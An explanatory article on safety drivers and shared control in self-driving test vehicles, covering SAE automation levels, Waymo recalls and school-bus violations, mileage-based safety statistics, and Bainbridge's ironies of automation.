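# Safety drivers and shared control in self-driving vehicles under development

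## What a safety driver does and how driving is divided between person and machine

A self-driving car under development can already steer, accelerate and brake in ordinary traffic, but it still makes mistakes that could kill someone. Developers test these cars on public roads because no simulator or test track reproduces everything that happens in traffic, and they usually keep a person at hand to catch the mistakes. The best-known arrangement uses a safety driver, a trained employee who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and takes over when necessary. Standards documents call this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". Some developers rely instead on an employee in the passenger seat, staff in a remote centre, or the customer who bought the car.

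### A supervised test drive

Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry guide, managers brief the crew before a trip on software changes since their last one, what the system still does badly, the route and the weather. The crew then walks round the car and checks the tyres, lights and sensors.

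The same guide recommends at least two people on board during early testing. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* described the usual pair in 2018 as a driver with fingers lightly cupped round the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals, and a colleague beside the driver with a laptop. The colleague, called the second operator or co-pilot, reads the system's display, logs events and warns the driver.

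When a research crew at the University of Illinois sets off, the experimenter calls "clear", a lookout answers "ready" or "wait", and the safety driver calls "moving". Once the system is driving, the safety driver has to follow both the traffic and the car's reaction to it, and the second operator helps by talking. On an automated truck that Advanced Fleet Management Consulting described, the person on the right says "left corner pocket" when a vehicle is at the truck's left rear corner, and the person on the left checks the mirror and confirms it.

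If the car approaches a row of construction cones without slowing down, the safety driver presses the brake. Under the University of Illinois' *Vehicle Safety Procedures*, touching the brake or steering wheel ends computer control. The lookout and the experimenter have emergency buttons that also cut off the computer, but the buttons do not stop the car, so the safety driver must still stop it.

A takeover is a transfer of control from the system to a person, and a disengagement is the end of automated driving during a trip. One event can be both, but the terms are not interchangeable, since a system can shut itself off and a crew can switch it off to take a break. California's testing rules, as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium quoted them in 2019, counted only disengagements that followed a technical failure or that safe operation required. Everyday usage is so much looser that the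 consortium explained the word once and then declined to use it, so published counts may not be comparable.

The driver steers past the cones by hand. The second operator types a note, the car stores a record of the takeover, and the driver switches the system back on when the road ahead is clear. At the end of the shift, the crew reviews the day's interventions with the engineers.

### Who watches the road and who is the fallback

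The dynamic driving task is the job that passes between the safety driver and the automated system. It covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, and planning and carrying out responses to events on the road. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels, 0 to 5, according to what the person and the machine are each meant to do. At Levels 0 and 1, the person does all or most of the driving. At higher levels, safety depends on who watches the road and who is the fallback, responsible for bringing the car to safety when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for.

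- **Level 2 (partial driving automation).** The system steers and controls speed. The person watches the road at all times and is the fallback. People commonly call these systems driver assistance too, although in SAE's list that is the name of Level 1.
- **Level 3.** The system performs the whole driving task, watching included, under set conditions. The person may look away but must take over when called.
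- **Level 4.** The system performs the whole task under set conditions and is its own fallback.
- **Level 5.** As Level 4, but on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

A system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system, or ADS. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3 this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so one car can offer Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and Level 2 everywhere else.

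The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain. They include the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which a system is designed. The domain may be slow motorway traffic for one feature and a single neighbourhood in good weather for another.

A Level 4 car with nobody in it needs a way to stop safely. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state's draft testing rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Ideally, the car pulls over to the kerb. KYMA's *California startups now testing driverless cars on roads* (2021) described a driverless Waymo van in Phoenix that instead paused in the street, apparently because of construction cones, until a member of staff came to fetch it. Stopping in the street avoids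 the danger of driving on but may create a smaller danger for the traffic behind.

The levels can mislead when applied to prototypes because they describe what a system is designed to do. SAE International specifies that a "role" means the expected role, not actual performance. A Level 4 prototype is designed to be its own fallback, but during road testing the fallback is the person in the driver's seat. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China who worked with Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. When the Level 3 cars met something too difficult, they prompted the driver to take over, while the Level 4 cars went into a safe state, for instance by pulling over, and waited. Neither kind could handle everything, so the driver's main duty in both was to judge whether the car could handle a situation and to step in before it became dangerous.

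A safety driver's job is very close to what the owner of a Level 2 car has to do. The industry's guidance, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), applies to trained test drivers of Level 3 to 5 prototypes but excludes Level 2.

### The people around an unfinished system

News reports call almost anyone connected with a self-driving car an "operator," but these people differ in where they are and what they can physically do to the car.

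| Person | Place | Watches the road throughout? | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat of a test vehicle | Yes | Steer, brake, accelerate |
| Second operator | Another seat of the test vehicle | In part; also reads the display | Warn the driver, log events |
| Safety monitor | In a robotaxi, often in the passenger seat | Yes | Stop the car or call for help |
| Owner using a Level 2 system | Driver's seat of their own car | Yes | Steer, brake, accelerate |
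| Level 3 driver | Driver's seat of their own car | No, until the system calls | Steer, brake, accelerate after taking over |
| Remote operator | Outside the vehicle | While driving it | Steer and brake over a data link |
| Remote assistant | Outside the vehicle | No | Advise the system, which goes on driving |

Safety monitors have much less control over the car than safety drivers. In 2021 the robotaxi developer Pony.ai seated an employee on the passenger side with a red button that could stop the car, and its rival Cruise had a similar arrangement at night in San Francisco, as KYMA reported. A button is enough when the car only needs to stop, but it is of little use when the car has to swerve or has already stopped somewhere it shouldn't be.

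Remote staff cause the most confusion. California's 2026 text distinguishes a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or a revised goal but may not drive it. In 2021, Pony.ai's chief executive described a "remote operator" who would guide cars in trouble, which California would class as an assistant. Waymo used only assistants at the time. Nathaniel Fairfield, a Waymo software engineer, said the company did not think remote humans added safety by taking the controls, and he pointed to the risk of a bad wireless connection. But an assistant who advises cars that have stopped for help offers no protection when a car has misjudged a junction and is already moving through it.

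### Three ways to combine person and machine

In **supervision**, the machine drives while the person watches, ready to intervene. Safety drivers work this way. An everyday example is a motorway commute with a Level 2 system, which keeps the car in its lane and maintains its distance from the car in front. The system gives no warning when it misreads a lane marking, so the person has to notice the mistake.

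In **takeover on request**, the machine drives while the person does something else, and it alerts the person when it needs help. A Level 3 driver in a traffic jam can read email until the car signals them to take over. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a snowstorm as an example of what prompts the alert. The person doesn't have to watch the road but keeps some responsibility. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces a role table in which the Level 3 user must also respond to certain failures in the vehicle itself. The weakness of this arrangement is that the system has to recognise its own problems in time, and it won't issue an alert about a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

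In **shared control**, the person and the machine steer or brake at the same time. Many ordinary cars do this for a second or two with lane-keeping assistance. When the car drifts towards the line, a motor nudges the wheel back, and the driver can go along with the nudge or resist it. The driver never stops driving, so never has to take back control, but the driver and the machine can push in opposite directions. SAE's levels cover only sustained automation, so they exclude lane-keeping assistance, which steps in for a moment.

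In most test vehicles, the person and the computer do not share control. For 23 of the 26 drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed, the automation shut down once the driver took control, so either the computer or the person was driving at any given moment.

### From a takeover to the next software version

When a safety driver takes over, this may prevent a crash, and it also produces a record of a possible software error. Developers rely on these records to improve the software.

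Engineers use the recording from the cones to rebuild the scene in a simulator. They run the software without the driver's braking to see whether the car would have hit the cones or only braked later than the driver liked. If the fault is real, they change the software, for example by training it on more pictures of roadworks. They then test the change and rerun older scenes to check that it hasn't broken anything that used to work (regression testing). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants the new version to pass these tests before a crew takes it out, and wants any remaining weakness added to the list for the next morning's briefing. Crews then drive the updated version in the test fleet and find new failures.

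One of the drivers in China had reported problems at the same intersection several times, but the car kept failing there. Drivers also told Chu and colleagues that they had to relearn how the car behaved after each update, and that engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed. One driver had needed about a year to get to know the car.

Safety drivers also face conflicting demands about when to take over. Braking at the first doubt is safe, but it keeps engineers from learning what the car would have done. Simulation can only partly show them, because it relies on invented reactions from everyone else on the road. One driver's company therefore wanted its crews to intervene less quickly, while another driver's manager told crews never to probe the car's limits. Argo AI, which was developing self-driving technology for Ford, had what its president, Peter Rander, called a "no heroes"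 policy, under which drivers should not let the car get too close to trouble just to see what it does.

This daily cycle is part of a longer process that ends with the safety driver leaving the car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the order: testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, then applying to offer commercial service. Makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase and write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The mileage requirement alone is easy to meet, since a fleet of 100 cars needs only 500 miles per car.

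According to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro began testing their robotaxi with a person at the wheel in December 2025. They received California's driverless permit in May 2026 and started driverless tests that November, with a public launch planned for early 2027. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026) adds that Nuro also relied on large-scale simulation and on trials with empty cars at a closed course in Las Vegas. In Houston, where the companies are also testing, a human operator was still at the wheel.

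### When is a person in the loop enough?

All these arrangements rest on the assumption that software not yet fit to drive alone is fit for public roads if someone is there to catch its mistakes. That assumption failed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian.

Part of the answer is arithmetic. The time budget is the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which a person can still prevent the crash. If a pedestrian steps out at a distance *d* in front of a car moving at speed *v*, and the brakes slow the car at a rate *a*, the budget is

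*T* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

If a pedestrian appears 40 metres ahead on a dry road, a car braking hard, at about 7 metres per second squared, needs 13 metres to stop from 30 mph. That leaves the person 2 seconds before braking must begin. At 45 mph the car needs 29 metres, which leaves about half a second. An ordinary driver uses that time to notice the pedestrian and move a foot to the brake, but a safety driver may also spend some of it waiting to see whether the car has detected the pedestrian.

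The other part is attention, which becomes harder to maintain as the technology improves. People who have come to expect a machine to work tend to monitor it less well, which psychologists call automation complacency. In its advice on choosing test drivers, the consortium's guide notes that as errors become rarer, the driver has to stay vigilant for longer stretches between them.

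## Why driving software keeps failing while it improves

Driving software usually works in three stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects around the car. Prediction estimates what each object will do in the next few seconds, and planning chooses the car's own path and speed. Engineers write some of this software as rules and train the rest on recordings of real driving. They correct the mistakes they find in road testing, so failures become rarer, but failures still happen for reasons that have little to do with carelessness.

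The best public evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no safety driver can brake before a mistake becomes visible. When Waymo finds a safety defect, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and describes in the filing what went wrong. It usually carries out the recall by sending new software to the cars or stopping them from driving in certain places, rather than taking them to a garage.

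### Situations too rare to learn from

One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few officers on foot, and very few who are hidden from view halfway through a signal, so software has few examples to learn from.

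Lessons from one rare event can also be wrong for the next. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a moving Waymo in November 2025. The car braked hard, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car off. Staying put after a collision is usually right. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise instead pulled over after a crash and dragged a woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

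Engineers call this the long tail, meaning a great many types of hazard that are each rare. Nobody knows the true list, but we can illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose the software mishandles 10,000 types of hazard. The most common occurs once every 100,000 miles, the second once every 200,000, the third once every 300,000, and so on down to the rarest, which occurs once every billion miles. Suppose also that engineers repair each type perfectly as soon as one car encounters it. A type that occurs *f* times per mile remains unseen after *M* miles with probability e^(−*fM*), and the remaining failure rate is the sum of the rates of the unseen types.

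| Test miles | Types met and repaired | Failure rate left | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10,200 |
| 1 million | about 70 | 65% | 15,800 |
| 10 million | about 500 | 41% | 24,800 |
| 100 million | about 2,800 | 19% | 54,900 |

In this model, repairs made during the first million miles remove about a third of the failures, and repairs over the next nine million remove about a third of the rest. All of the remaining risk then comes from types of hazard that no car in the fleet has encountered. The model is optimistic because real repairs are imperfect and some cause new faults. It also treats every hazard as equally dangerous, so it may obscure a rare but deadly type.

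Based on the last column, a safety driver who covers 100 miles a shift would encounter a failure about once every 100 shifts at the start and once every 550 at the end.

### How one error becomes a wrong manoeuvre

Each stage of the software uses the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can lead to a manoeuvre that would have been sensible if that output had been right. The first mistake can be in perception, as when Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian in Tempe, or in prediction, as in Waymo's best-documented failure.

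Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping or starting to stop for these buses, then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long moved out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, it sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was blocking the bus, so the planner moved the car.

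The same fault shows how an update to one part of the software can change how another part behaves. Nobody had altered the feature for priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. It became dangerous when a different part of the software began sending it different predictions. Regression tests will catch such a fault only if they include a scene that triggers it, in this case a car waiting beside a stopped school bus.

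The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

### School-bus violations after the update

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that it had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars by mid-January 2026. The district complained on 20 November that five had happened since Waymo reported the update on 5 November. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because installation took until 17 November, but old software can't explain the violation on 19 December described in The Independent's *Waymo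 cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests, and its transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

A case on 12 January had a different cause, a wrong answer from a human assistant. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus. Its software registered uncertainty and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

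In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. The rate per mile could still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet was growing. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement". According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post and a weak source, Waymo also says it has had no citations since March. The fix probably reduced the problem but clearly didn't end it.

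### False alarms and missed hazards

Perception produces probabilities, and the car has to act on them. Suppose a shape on the road has probability *p* of being a real obstacle, a needless stop costs *F* and a missed obstacle costs *M*. Braking is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an obstacle is 999 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should brake at any probability above 0.1%. It will brake for many shadows and plastic bags. Suppose one doubtful shape in 10,000 is a real obstacle, and the software recognises 99% of the real ones and mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for obstacles. It will brake for nothing about 100 times for each real obstacle it catches. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the car then misses more real obstacles. Better sensors and training reduce both kinds of error, though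 some trade-off always remains.

Needless stops can also hurt people. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of these look like the other driver's fault (24 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or red light), but a couple may have followed phantom braking, or braking for something that isn't there. In one, the Waymo had stopped after detecting "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed.

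In the most dramatic crash, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI concluded that Waymo's mistakes in these crashes almost always came from excessive caution. But its review relied on Waymo's own crash reports and left out incidents in which nobody was hurt and no airbag went off.

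### New roads, speeds and weather

Developers start in places their software can handle and then widen the operational design domain. Each extension adds hazards that were absent from the earlier miles, and may make a previously adequate response dangerous.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Perception had worked, but the response was wrong, because slowing down is reasonable in a puddle but doesn't help in water that can carry off a car.

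Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely. These limits took effect on the day of the accident, much sooner than retrained and tested software could have, but they did not make the cars better at judging water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

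Freeways have been harder for Waymo, which began carrying passengers on them in 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began returning them on 25 June.

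The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November a Waymo also tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles without a software remedy ready. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

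Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with "autonomous specialists behind the wheel" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The company has gone back to safety drivers on freeways less than five months after it thought it had fixed the fault.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

If software always has some failures left, a developer needs to know whether they are rare enough. Finding this out for fatal failures takes an enormous amount of driving, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile.

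Suppose a system causes deaths at a constant rate *r* per mile, independently from one mile to the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a developer needs a death-free record so long that a system with rate *r* would achieve it with probability of at most 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

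*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below that of human drivers. The study uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0, by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was higher, at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles because a higher human death rate is easier to beat.

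A developer would have to wait for about 96 deaths to estimate its vehicles' death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that the rate was below that of human drivers. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. That record still doesn't meet the formula's requirement, partly because it includes a death. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. The motorcyclist may well have been at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the 3.0 in the formula to 4.74 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

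The bigger difficulty is that *r* has to stay constant, but developers keep changing the software. Understanding AI estimated that Waymo was driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. At that pace, the release behind the school-bus failures covered about 30 million miles in its two months of wide use. Even with no deaths, those miles would have shown only that the release's death rate was below 10 per 100 million miles, a limit about nine times the human rate.

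Most of the software carries over after an update, so restarting the mile count from zero would be too strict. A developer could instead give the old miles partial weight, as *n*(new) + *w* × *n*(old), with *w* between 0 and 1, but no one has a reliable way to choose *w*. For example, a change to the prediction method invalidated years of evidence about school buses, which would have been hard to foresee.

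### What simulation and lesser crashes can add

Simulation helps with the problem of updates. A crash rate is a sum over types of situation, *r* = Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is how often situation *i* occurs per mile and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the software crashes in it. Developers can estimate the frequencies from road driving. They can then simulate a rare situation thousands of times, with small variations, to estimate *p*ᵢ for a new release before any car drives with it, rather than wait for the situation to happen again on the road. However, the simulated reactions of other road users are invented, and the sum omits situations nobody has thought of, so the long tail limits simulation too.

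Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause a serious injury or a death. By the formula above, 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or 14 million without a serious one, would be enough for 95% confidence. A real fleet will have some crashes and so need more miles, but it can still get a firm result within a year or two.

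Researchers can't predict deaths precisely from less serious crashes, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in its estimate for human drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with the 404 it would have expected from human drivers. The number of deaths per 1,000 injury crashes is probably different too, so the ratio for human drivers can't simply be applied to driverless cars.

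### Fewer crashes than people, and stranger failures

Waymo does much better than human drivers on the crashes that can be counted. The most useful check on its own figures is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
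|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |

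The 95% reduction is based on about 3 serious crashes, where Waymo would have expected 58 from human drivers. Although 3 is a small count, luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only about 9, which would still be 85% fewer than 58.

One better objection is that Waymo does its own analysis, although it publishes the data, the law requires the crash reports, and the methods have been peer reviewed. Another is that its human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, as well as older cars, because nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. A car can therefore beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, and its benchmark leaves out freeways, where California found the cars to be a hazard.

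IIHS had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its results also varied between cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. On the other hand, people fail to report about half of all crashes, which would make the human record look better than it is. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the result doesn't show how safe their robotaxis are.

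Raw crash counts can mislead in the opposite direction. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per mile fell.

The advantage over human drivers is probably real on city streets, but crash rates leave out most of the failures in this section. The school-bus violations in the 2025 recall and the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 involved no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash tables, even though children and road workers may have been close by. People break the school-bus law too, and the Austin district records more than 7,000 violations a year by all drivers. People do it because they're impatient or not looking. Few would stop, wait and then drive on because they thought they were in the bus's way.

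Some of the crashes are also odd. In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles. NHTSA said several of the incidents were collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

Software failures also repeat across a fleet. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but seven Waymos with the same software entered closed lanes on the same day.

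This makes the car's mistakes hard for a safety driver to anticipate. People expect a machine to struggle where they would, such as at a crowded junction or in heavy rain, and they may relax on an empty street with a chain across it.

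## How much danger a supervising human can remove

A safety driver doesn't make the software fail less often, but can stop some of its failures from becoming crashes. If the software fails dangerously *f* times per mile, and the driver fails to avert a fraction *m* of those failures, the software's mistakes cause crashes at a rate of

*R* = *f* × *m*

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, put this product at the centre of a safety case, a structured argument that a test programme is safe enough for public roads. They added that *m* depends on *f*, because people supervise a machine that fails every day differently from one that fails once a year. They argued that supervision gets harder as the software matures.

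Their safety case therefore has to show that the driver is alert and can respond in time, that the driver then handles the failure properly, and that the software fails in a way that people can supervise. Because the last claim is about the software, an update can undermine the safety case even if it makes the software better.

### When better software means more crashes

The table shows how this could happen. All the failure and miss rates are invented, and each driver covers 100 miles a shift.

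| Miles between dangerous failures | Shifts between failures, per driver | Failures the driver misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 50 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 4 | 4 million |

Between the first row and the second, the software becomes ten times better, but the supervised car crashes twice as often. In the third row, the software is a hundred times better than in the first, but the supervised car is only as safe as it was with the original software. A driver at that stage would encounter a dangerous failure about once in four years of full-time work.

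Supervised driving becomes more dangerous when misses rise by a larger factor than failures fall, or

*m*(new) / *m*(old) > *f*(old) / *f*(new)

Here the share of failures the driver missed rose twentyfold, while failures fell tenfold. If that share had risen only fivefold, to 1 in 200, the car would have gone 2 million miles between crashes, and the update would have made it safer. The crash rate can't exceed the software's failure rate, because the driver can't miss more than all of the failures. Once the software fails less than once in a million miles, the car is safer than in the first row even if the driver catches none of the failures.

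The miss rate can rise even if drivers are not getting worse. Suppose nine of every ten failures in the first row are easy and drivers always catch them, while drivers miss 1 in 100 of the hard ones. If engineers repair all the easy failures, the miss rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the number of crashes stays the same. Repairs that add no new faults can increase crashes only if drivers get worse at catching the remaining failures. In the second row, drivers would have to miss twice as many of the hard failures as before.

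Developers can't easily check which row they are in. The formula for death-free miles also applies to failures. To show with 95% confidence that drivers miss less than a fraction *m* of dangerous failures, a developer needs about 3/*m* failures without a miss. For a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, drivers would have to catch about 3,000 consecutive dangerous failures. At one failure per 10,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles, and the software will have changed many times by then.

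Drivers can also learn to trust a system in a particular situation even when its overall failure rate is high. InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* describes a trial of Tesla's Level 2 system by AMCI, an automotive research firm. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times in just over 1,000 miles, or roughly once every 13 miles, which should be often enough to keep a driver alert. But the system could handle the same scenario dozens of times before it failed there. Someone who has watched forty clean left turns will probably expect the next one to go well too, even if the car often fails elsewhere.

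The crash record of a supervised car measures *f* × *m*, so it can't show how good the software on its own is. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a paper on driving software built around large neural networks, concludes that a safety case for Tesla's system should treat driver monitoring, the display and the way people intervene as parts of the system.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

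Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic explanation of why people become worse supervisors. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, where control-room operators monitored automatic processes.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, and the operator is out of practice because the machine has been doing the normal work. Better automation fails less often, which gives the operator even less practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

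Safety drivers differ from Bainbridge's plant operators in ways that weaken some steps in her argument. The step about lost practice probably applies least. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators could move a process smoothly to a new level while novices overshot and oscillated, and that an operator who only monitors may become a novice again. But a safety driver keeps practising, by steering by hand between automated stretches and probably by driving home afterwards.

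Ordinary driving doesn't teach people how to take the wheel from a car that is already turning the wrong way. Instructors can teach this on a closed track by triggering faults on purpose, but they can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. For that reason, Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

She also considers what the operator knows at the moment of takeover. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can't do this and must decide on very little information. A safety driver who has been watching the road already knows about the cyclist ahead, but may not know whether the software has detected the cyclist. The drivers in China who had to relearn the car after each update lost this knowledge of the software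 each time.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring is harder to answer. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. City traffic is much busier than that, so the limit may not apply directly. But a driver can watch the traffic with interest and still stop checking how the car responds to it, and a freeway at night is much more like the display she described. Developers can schedule breaks and let two trained people swap seats, but half an hour is a small part of a shift. Researchers have since measured lapses of attention in people who supervise automated cars.

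Giving the supervising person something to do doesn't necessarily keep them attentive. Plant managers had operators keep a log to make them pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A second operator who types notes all day could fall into the same habit. Bainbridge also warned that adding artificial failures, another common suggestion, would make operators stop trusting the system.

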